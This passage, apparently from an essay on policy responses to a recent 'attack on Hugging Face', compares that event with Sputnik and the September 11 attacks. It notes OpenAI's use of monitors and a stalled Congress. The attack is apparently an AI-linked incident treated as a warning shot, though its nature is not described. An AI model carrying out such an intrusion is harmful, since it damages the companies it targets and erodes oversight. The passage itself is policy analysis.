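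The response to a single attack can disprove the claim that people will always ignore a warning, but it can't show how they usually respond. This attack was unusually hard to ignore because the victim was a technology company that could detect the intrusion and chose to disclose it. It also harmed no one physically, so it is weak evidence of how governments would respond to an incident that killed people. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get", but a single case can't show whether that is true.

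The more hopeful view is that a shock makes reform possible. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Within a year, the United States had created NASA and passed a law to fund the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Americans saw Sputnik as a sign that a rival was ahead, so the remedy was to do more. The attack on Hugging Face instead gives people a reason to do less or go more slowly, which is harder when they fear a rival.

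Both views hold that the response to a shock depends on what was prepared beforehand. NASA, for example, grew out of an existing aeronautics agency. Yudkowsky and Soares give the darker example of American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government and used the September 11 attacks to do it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI moved quickly where it had something ready, such as the monitors it already used on other work. Congress had several competing proposals but no agreed plan.

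President Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA almost ten months after Sputnik. As of mid-December 2026, only five months have passed since the attack, and the Congress elected in November doesn't meet until January. It is too early to rule out further action.
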